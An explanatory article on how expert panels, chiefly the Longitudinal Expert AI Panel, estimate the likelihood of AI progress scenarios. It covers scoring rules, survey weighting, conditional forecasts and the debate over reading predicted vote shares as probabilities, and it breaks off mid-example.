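# Expert panel estimates of how likely AI scenarios are, and how they shift as target dates approach

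## What does it mean to ask a panel how likely an AI scenario is?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts about something uncertain. Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate how likely various outcomes are, usually by a given year such as 2030 or 2040. They can follow some trends, such as the price of computing power, without asking experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, defends asking them because other aspects of AI progress are harder to quantify. It counts 19 surveys on when machines will reach roughly human-level ability, the earliest from 1972.

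A typical question is how likely "rapid" AI progress is by the end of 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, put a version of it to its members in its first survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording, which describes three possible worlds. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelance engineer can outperform it, a single AI agent can write a prize-calibre novel and negotiate the film contract, and household robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. The researchers count only what AI systems can do at a human professional's cost and reliability, whether or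 not anyone uses them for it.

Each of these descriptions is a scenario, a picture of a possible future that combines several developments. Combining them makes the future easier to imagine but harder to judge, since robots may lag while software advances quickly. Read literally, a scenario also requires every development in it to happen, so a panelist who gives an even chance to each of four independent developments should give only about 6% to all four together. LEAP's researchers therefore ask which scenario fits best overall.

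A panel is a group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly, and a wave is one round of the survey. The target date, by which somebody will judge the outcome, is the end of 2030. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the target date. It is about five and a half years for a panelist who answered in the summer of 2025 and a little over four years for one who answers in October 2026.

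LEAP asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than asking directly how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal objects to reading such a percentage as the chance of the scenario.

### The forms an answer can take

Researchers might ask a hypothetical panelist, Ana, for the probability that AI will outperform every freelance software engineer by the end of 2030, and she might answer 20%. This is a fixed-year question, because the researchers choose the year and Ana gives the probability. In a fixed-probability question, they choose a probability, such as 50%, and she gives the year by which the event is that likely to have happened, such as 2038. If Ana's beliefs are consistent, both answers are points on a single rising curve that shows the probability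 of the event having happened by each year.

Many questions are about an amount. For example, Ana might be asked what share of American work hours will involve generative AI in 2030, and give 10%, 20% and 35% as her 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. This means she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 10%, an even chance that it will be below 20%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 35%. The gap between her lowest and highest numbers shows how unsure she is. Researchers can also ask for the change between today's level and the level at the target date. LEAP did this for jobs, using the count on 1 January 2025 as the baseline.

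On a scenario question, Ana may have to divide 100% among the options, such as 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. When researchers combine a panel's answers, the averages will also add up to 100%, but the medians (the middle answers) may not. Suppose three people answer 60/30/10, 20/50/30 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 30% and 30%, which add up to only 80%, while the averages are 30%, 33.3% and 36.7%. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report averages for their scenario question, although they use medians nearly everywhere else.

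Any of these forms can carry a condition. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event happens, and readers who drop the assumption will misread the number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an example from LEAP's eighth wave. The researchers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which they defined as AI that outperforms top professionals across essentially all non-physical work at a limited cost. The median expert said 80%. They then asked when this would happen, assuming it did, and the median answer was 2050, with 2039 and 2065 as the 25% and 75% quantiles. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%.

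A panel's headline number also leaves out how widely individual views vary. When LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, the median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. "The panel thinks 60%" means that 60% was the middle estimate, which can be true even if few of the experts hold that view themselves.

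### Belief, outcome and score

When Ana gives a 20% chance that AI will have overtaken every freelance engineer by the end of 2030, she is expressing a degree of belief. She finds the event about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. A gambler can check the odds of rolling a six by rolling a die six hundred times and counting the sixes, but 2030 happens only once, so neither outcome would prove Ana's 20% wrong.

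Beliefs of this kind can be careless, and the stated number may not be the real belief. Murphy and colleagues warn that respondents sometimes use a survey to express what they want instead of what they expect. Researchers can counter this by scoring the forecasts and paying for accuracy, but they first need to agree on what happened. Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, for deciding the outcome of a question. Under the criteria for a LEAP question on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI, the score comes from Epoch AI, the organisation that develops the test. Outside experts step in if Epoch's figures are unavailable or the problems change. Good criteria are hard to write, and the LEAP team had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

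Because no instrument measures "rapid progress", LEAP will ask the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 which scenario best matches what has happened. This is intersubjective resolution in the broad sense that a group's statements decide the outcome where no outside measurement exists. Murphy and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for outcomes that researchers derive from the panel's own forecasts, and they class the 2030 vote as "ground truth", since the vote is what panelists had to predict.

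Once there is an outcome, the usual score for a probability is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Ana said 0.2, so:

- if the event happens, her score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64;
- if it does not, her score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If Ana believes the chance is 20%, she can expect a score of 0.16 by reporting 20%, 0.20 by reporting 0% and 0.25 by reporting 50%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating one's true belief gives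 the best expected score. Unsquared error is not a proper rule. Under it, Ana could expect 0.32 by reporting 20% and only 0.20 by reporting 0%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

Proper scoring rules exist for quantiles too. For the 25% quantile, they penalize each unit of overshoot three times as heavily as a unit of undershoot, which encourages forecasters to give a number they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues caution that if only the top performers win large prizes, forecasters may gain by giving more extreme answers than they believe, even when the underlying score is proper.

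You can't judge a forecaster well from a single Brier score, because a sensible forecast of 20% will score 0.64 one time in five. With many questions, you can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance to each of many events, about 70% of them happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving rain a higher probability on days when it does rain than on days when it doesn't.

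For long-range AI questions, such a record hardly exists yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Near-term questions are one way to start building a record. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the measurements, had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Researchers can check accuracy on such questions, but it may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

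Repeating a question shows how a panel revises its estimate for the same target date. Revisions are easiest to interpret among matched respondents, those who answered in both waves, because changes in who took part cannot explain them. The eighth wave repeated a first-wave question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale on which level 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expected level among matched experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. This rise shows that the experts' beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. The researchers do not plan to resolve the question because they consider it inherently subjective.

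### From Michie's poll to a standing panel

The 1972 poll covered sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the following year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports in its summary *Michie Survey* that his paper gives little detail about the method and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Respondents estimated the number of years before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post on behalf of Kaj Sotala, reports that nobody chose five years, one expert chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty.

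The median of those 63 answers was fifty years, which pointed to 2022. The options were coarse, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Respondents also could not say how sure they were. Still, the poll recorded the expectations of a whole group, and the dataset AI Impacts used for comparison has only about a dozen other predictions from that time.

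Later surveys included probabilities. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists a 2009 poll of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, which produced estimates of when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It also warns that several of the groups in such surveys probably contain too many people who are especially optimistic about early success.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wanted opinions from more than one research community. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. To avoid loaded terms, the survey used a new one, "high-level machine intelligence",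 for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

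The 2040 figure depends a good deal on who answered. Participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups lay between 2048 and 2050. At the 90% level, 16.5% of respondents answered "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, which makes the reported dates earlier. Some critics refused to take part, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer, but only three replied, too few to tell. They said they aimed to "gauge the perception" and did not claim to offer well-founded predictions.

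AI Impacts began its own series, now known as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016. It asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about concrete milestones as well as human-level AI. Later rounds repeated nearly the same questions, so answers could be compared across years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round. Each round used mostly a new sample, but other researchers matched some respondents to their earlier answers.

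The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and had them try to persuade one another. Some of its questions had near target dates, so the Forecasting Research Institute could publish a first assessment of the forecasts' accuracy in September 2025.

LEAP combined these elements in what Murphy and colleagues describe as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The same people answer new questions roughly every month. They see the resolution criteria when they answer, and prizes depend on proper scoring rules, whereas the AI Impacts surveys paid participants, if at all, only for taking part. The team plans to run LEAP for at least three years and to revisit old questions from the second year.

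## How do today's expert panels put numbers on AI scenarios?

LEAP's numbers depend first on who takes part. Murphy and colleagues wanted experts a policymaker would consult about AI, so they listed candidates in four fields. For computer science, they chose highly cited AI researchers of different ages and researchers who wrote the best-rated papers at leading machine-learning conferences. For economics, they chose highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent American economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, they looked for contributors to frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) and staff at heavily funded AI companies. For policy, they invited researchers at think tanks and similar institutions. They also added people from *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential figures in AI. Invitees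 could recommend others, which produced another 172 names.

The lists for the four fields began with 1,773 names, and the team extended them to 4,013 to find enough participants. Of those, 280 people (about 7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was lowest in industry, at 3.5%, and highest in policy, at about 11%. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts on the panel itself, probably because they include people who joined by recommendation and other routes. The panel has 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists and about four in five of the economists are professors. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

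Two other groups answer the same questions for comparison: 60 of the 67 superforecasters the team invited, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public participants had already worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks, so they are probably more patient with forecasting questions than most people. The researchers also sought out Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school, because too few had signed up.

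### Pay, effort and weighting

A typical LEAP survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $166.67 for each survey they complete, or $2,000 for a full year. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The true times may be longer, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up. Nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

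Because the flat payment doesn't depend on accuracy, LEAP adds prizes for accurate forecasts. The team also awards prizes for the best written explanations, which people and language models judge together. It keeps the criteria secret so that forecasters can't tailor their explanations to them.

Even careful answers can mislead if the people giving them aren't representative. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to direct resources towards improving the world. Only 14% of those invited did. The definition of such ties was broad, since working on AI safety or catastrophic risk was enough to qualify. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents.

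To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues use raking, a standard technique in opinion polling. It gives every respondent a weight so that the weighted sample resembles the invitation list. Correcting only for ties to effective altruism would count each respondent with such ties as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2 people, which would bring the share down from 28% to 14%. Correcting only for lab employment would count each lab employee as 2.25 people. But some lab employees also have ties to effective altruism, so each correction changes the result of the other. Raking therefore adjusts one characteristic after another, repeatedly, until the totals settle. The LEAP team also rakes on age, gender, education, experience and continent, and gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. After weighting, people with ties to effective altruism make up 12% of the sample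 and lab employees 16%.

Murphy and colleagues report that weighting leaves their main findings unchanged. This is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists did not drive the results, but weaker evidence that the shortage of lab employees didn't affect them. Raking can only correct for characteristics that the researchers recorded, and fewer than 30 lab employees represent all the others on the list. If those who answered were more cautious about AI than the colleagues who ignored the invitation, counting each of them twice would increase the bias.

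The number of experts completing a survey also fell, by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% between the second and third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 participants in the second round, but a 23% loss from 339 would leave about 261, so the two counts probably define participation differently. Either way, most of the loss came early, perhaps because many people tried one survey and decided against a monthly commitment. If those who left expected less from AI than those who stayed, the panel's average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

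### The three scenarios and the first answers

LEAP's scenarios for 2030 cover much more than freelance software. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the nearly identical set used in its separate survey about the American economy. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, tops up an online grocery order and, in some homes, unloads the dishwasher. In the moderate scenario, AI is more of a collaborator. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or even days, and it outperforms software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.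 In LEAP's version, AI also develops new cures for cancer by itself.

In the first wave, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario in 2030 and 23% to choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. For the rapid scenario, the median answer was 20%, with a quarter of the experts giving 10% or less and another quarter giving 30% or more. In the written explanations, one expert wrote, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged." Two others drew different conclusions from the same recent history. One thought that nothing since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while the other called the progress of the past three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow in the next five.

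Most of the panel expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. In January 2025, for instance, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Murphy and colleagues treat the rapid scenario as the closest of the three to such claims, though they note the match is loose.

The first wave's question about AI's impact on society by 2040 used the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by the size of their impact, as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. The videocassette recorder is an example of a "technology of the year." The higher levels are technologies of the decade, of the century (electricity or the car) and of the millennium (the printing press or the Industrial Revolution). Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels.

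On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century by 2040, including a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium. They gave a 16% chance that it would be at or below the level of the videocassette recorder, which leaves about 21% for a technology of the decade. The public's average estimates were lower, at 43% for at least a technology of the century and 22% for at least a technology of the millennium.

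An expert can think rapid progress by 2030 is unlikely and still expect AI to rival electricity by 2040, because a moderate scenario in 2030 leaves ten more years for capabilities to improve and for people to put them to use.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A panel's answers can be spread out because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are fairly sure of different things. Consulting more experts won't help much if everyone is unsure, but if they disagree, it may be worth finding out who has the better argument.

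Murphy and colleagues illustrate how they tell the two apart with a question about work. They asked what percentage of American work hours generative AI would assist at various dates, as estimated by a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar one. The median expert said 18% for 2030. Panelists saw a figure of 2% for recent use, from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the level for November 2024. So a panelist who made a forecast by multiplying current use started from about half of what now looks like the best estimate.

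For this question, each expert gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers, then averaged the distributions to get a pooled one for the whole panel. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. If you picked an expert at random and then drew a number at random from that expert's distribution, it would fall in this range half the time.

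The next step uses the variance, a measure of spread that averages the squared distances from the mean. The variance of a pooled distribution always splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first part measures each expert's uncertainty, averaged across the panel, and the second measures disagreement between experts. Suppose a panel has two members, Ben and Carla. Ben's distribution has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 points, and Carla's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. Each mean is 10 points from the joint mean of 20%, so the variance between the means is 100. The total variance is 162.5, with 38% from uncertainty and 62% from disagreement.

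For AI-assisted work hours in 2030, 53% of the variance in the real panel's pooled distribution came from the experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them. The pooled standard deviation was 22 points, so the variance was about 484. Dividing that variance in those proportions and taking square roots gives standard deviations of about 16 points for a typical expert's own uncertainty and about 15 points for the spread of the experts' means.

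Both kinds of spread were much smaller for near dates. For 2025, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance. One can calculate from these figures that, from the 2025 forecasts to the 2030 forecasts, the experts' own uncertainty grew about three and a half times and their disagreement about four and a half times.

A weakness of this method is that variance depends heavily on the ends of each fitted curve, where the shape is the researchers' assumption. Three quantiles give little information about what a person thinks of extreme outcomes. In the raw answers, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, a range of 21 points. The median 25% quantile was 9% and the median 75% quantile was 28%, a range of 19 points. The similar widths support a roughly even split between disagreement among experts and individual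 experts' uncertainty, without relying on fitted curves.

Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. An expert's profession explains little of the disagreement, as differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy experts were small and rarely statistically significant. The researchers warn against treating the pooled distribution as the best available forecast, because earlier work has shown that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces one that is not well calibrated.

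### Forecasts that assume a scenario

A forecast of economic growth in 2050 combines judgements about how capable AI will become and how that will affect the economy. Two economists may both forecast 2.5% growth even if one expects weak AI and the other expects powerful AI with little economic effect. Researchers can separate these judgements by asking experts to forecast the same outcome under several AI scenarios.

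Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 policy professionals, along with 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Prizes went to the best explanations, whereas LEAP's prizes are for accuracy. The participating economists were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

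On average, the economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. With no scenario assumed, their median forecast for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) was 2.5% for both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, they forecast 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. The AI experts, a group that combines the industry and policy professionals, gave 3.7% and 5.3%.

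The economists' other forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress were more dramatic. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in labour force participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI and much of the rest to an ageing population. They call the changes large but not unprecedented, since growth was as fast after the Second World War and participation was as low before large numbers of women joined the workforce.

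The economists' forecasts did not converge when they assumed a scenario. Their pooled distribution for growth to 2030 ran from 0.7% at the 10th percentile to 4.6% at the 90th with no scenario assumed, and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress. Assuming a level of AI capability removes one source of doubt, but forecasters must then imagine an economy that nobody has seen. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how quickly AI will improve.

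In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts forecast dangers under the slow and rapid scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe and of financial losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI. The middle column shows their estimates with no scenario assumed, taken from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

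| Outcome | Slow progress by 2030 | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | – | $70 billion |

The institute's headline finding is that risk is roughly five times as high under rapid progress for both 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, although the absolute difference is less than one percentage point. The experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress. When the researchers divided each expert's AI risk by that expert's total risk, the median was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

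A question on democracy produced a similar pattern. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no scenario assumed, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classed as authoritarian.

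Other questions in the wave were not tied to a scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute researchers decided that this did not count, because the models had already been released and the criteria required a restriction on the release itself.

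### How the parts should add up

If the scenarios cover every possibility and only one can come true, a consistent forecaster's unconditional forecast is a weighted average of her conditional ones. For the probability of an event, the rule is:

P(event) = P(slow) × P(event if slow) + P(moderate) × P(event if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(event if rapid)

The same rule holds for the expected value of an amount, such as economic growth. The unconditional forecast must therefore lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. If a forecaster expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the three scenarios, an overall forecast of 4% would contradict those figures.

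In the economists' growth forecasts to 2030, the rapid scenario had a weight of 14.0% and a forecast of 3.3%, so it contributes 0.14 × 3.3, or about 0.46 points, to the overall (unconditional) forecast of 2.5%. The other two scenarios have a combined weight of 86% and must supply the remaining 2.04 points, so their growth must average about 2.4%. Karger and colleagues report that forecasts for the moderate scenario fell between the unconditional and rapid ones, so they were at least 2.5%. To keep the average at 2.4%, growth in the slow scenario could be no more than about 2.2%.

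This also explains why the economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% looks ordinary. They expect rapid progress to put growth about 0.8 points above that forecast, but at a weight of 14% this raises the average by only about a tenth of a point. The 2.5% partly reflects their doubt that the most powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it doesn't show how much growth they would expect from such AI.

The same check applies to the catastrophe forecasts. If the risk under moderate progress is at least as high as under slow progress, the risk by 2050 is at least 1% in every scenario and 5% in the rapid one. If *r* is the weight on rapid progress, the overall risk must then be at least 1% + *r* × 4%. The experts' overall figure was 2%, so *r* can be at most 25%. The 2030 figures give a limit of about 24%. In LEAP's first wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.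 If that share can serve as a probability, which critics dispute, the forecasts are consistent, but only if moderate progress is barely more dangerous than slow progress. The economists' weight of 14% would allow a larger difference.

This check is only rough. The rule applies to one person's probabilities and expected values, but the published figures are mostly medians across many people, which need not follow it. The figures are also rounded. A 0.3% chance may stand for anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, so the 2030 limit on *r* could be anywhere from 18% to 29%. A small mismatch therefore does not show that any expert was inconsistent.

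It is better to check each person's answers before combining them. Karger and colleagues looked for scenario probabilities that did not sum to 100% and for conditional forecasts that were inconsistent with the unconditional one. They wrote to the people concerned and invited them to revise. If someone did not, the researchers kept or dropped the forecasts depending on which check they had failed. The corrections made little difference to the group results.

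### Conditional forecasts and causes

The difference between two columns of the table may include more than the effect of rapid AI progress. A conditional forecast is what a forecaster expects if the condition holds, and worlds where it holds may differ from the others in many ways. For example, rapid progress is more likely if governments are racing one another, investors keep funding AI heavily and regulators hold back, and each of these could change the outcome by itself.

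Suppose the speed of AI progress has no effect on the risk of a global catastrophe, and there is an even chance of an arms race between great powers. With an arms race, the chance of rapid AI progress is 40% and the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause is 6%. Without one, those chances are 10% and 1%. Within each case, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether or not AI progress is rapid.

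Rapid progress then happens in 25% of cases (half of 40% plus half of 10%), and four-fifths of those cases involve an arms race. So the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%. Without rapid progress, only two-fifths of cases involve an arms race, and the chance is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1%, or 3%. A forecaster who understood this world perfectly would report a higher risk under rapid progress, but a government that slowed AI down without ending the arms race would not reduce the risk.

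In everyday phrasing, questions about effects are easy to confuse with questions about conditional probabilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. This question is about the effect of the victory, whereas a conditional probability would also reflect whatever made the victory more likely, such as a weakening economy that turned voters against the party in power.

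The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress in its report on the ninth wave. Many panelists probably did have a causal link in mind, since both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress would leave policymakers and society less time to adapt. But the estimates do not show how much of the fivefold difference comes from having less time to adapt and how much comes from other features of a world in which rapid progress happens.

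The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks, made by AI models. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and the institute presents this as a way to study how capabilities and policies shape risk. Automation makes it easy to try many more conditions, but the same caution applies, because each forecast still mixes the effect of the condition with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

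Researchers who want a causal estimate can ask for one, though the answer may be wrong. Karger and colleagues asked their participants how much each of six policies would change GDP and labour force participation, both with no scenario assumed and under rapid progress. In LEAP's first three waves, which included no such question about jobs, the median expert predicted that the number of white-collar jobs would grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues point out that they did not ask how much of the difference was due to AI, and a recession or an ageing workforce could account for some of it.

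### When the condition fails

Most conditional forecasts also can't be scored, because their conditions never occur. If 2030 matches the moderate scenario, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened under rapid progress. A betting market can handle this by returning everyone's stakes, and a survey can leave the forecast unscored.

Leaving it unscored does not reward dishonesty, but it weakens the reward for effort. Suppose the condition has probability *c* and a forecaster receives a Brier score only when it holds. If *q* is the chance she gives the event under that condition and *p* is the chance she reports, her expected penalty is *c* times the usual one:

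*c* × [*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²]

An honest answer still has the best expected score, but the expected penalty for any error is multiplied by *c*. At the economists' 14% for rapid progress, the penalty for a careless answer is about a seventh of what it would be on an ordinary question, so a busy expert might reasonably spend her time elsewhere. The scenarios people most want to understand are often the ones they think least likely, and experts have the least incentive to answer carefully about those.

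It may also be hard to settle whether a forecast's condition was met. In the economics study, a scenario counts as true if a panel of experts would judge it the best overall match to AI capabilities at the end of 2030. If software had reached the level in the rapid scenario but robots were still at the level in the slow one, the judges might split almost evenly, and a few votes would decide which set of forecasts could be tested.

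Even if it were clear which scenario had occurred, researchers would have to wait another twenty years to check the forecasts for 2050. They will also be able to check only one of the three scenarios. If progress is rapid, they will eventually learn whether the economists were right to expect annual growth of 3.5%, but they will never observe growth under slow or moderate progress. An accurate forecast for the rapid scenario therefore wouldn't show whether the panel was right about the difference between the scenarios.

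## Is a predicted share of votes a probability?

LEAP's figures for its three scenarios are predictions of how the panel will vote at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues, in the first version of their report (10 November 2025), presented the average answer of 23% for "rapid" as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

A share of votes and a probability both run from 0% to 100%, but they can differ widely. Yarrow Bouchard makes this point in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the forum post that began the dispute. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will take 55% of the national vote in 2020, his chance of winning might be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it is not 55%. A predicted share also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" answers 30% whether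 they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

### Three questions that sound alike

In taking up the objection, titotal separates three questions that the researchers could have asked:

- How likely is rapid progress by the end of 2030?
- How likely is the panel to pick "rapid" more often than either of the other scenarios?
- What share of the panel will pick "rapid"?

LEAP's researchers asked what share of the votes "rapid" would get. In a footnote, they described the question as if they had asked how likely "rapid" was to win the vote, and in the main text they reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

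In titotal's example, a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress but doesn't fully trust the panel to recognise it. If progress is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will win the vote. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance. Her probability that "rapid" wins is therefore:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

That is 36%, well above the 23% she gives to rapid progress. Even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid" and has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer is still 28%. She thinks progress will probably not be rapid, so she should expect more mistaken votes for "rapid" than against it. The two probabilities are equal only if the panel never errs or the two kinds of error cancel out.

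Now suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. She has to give one number, and the best one depends on how the researchers will score it. If they use squared error, an answer of *x* people has an expected penalty of:

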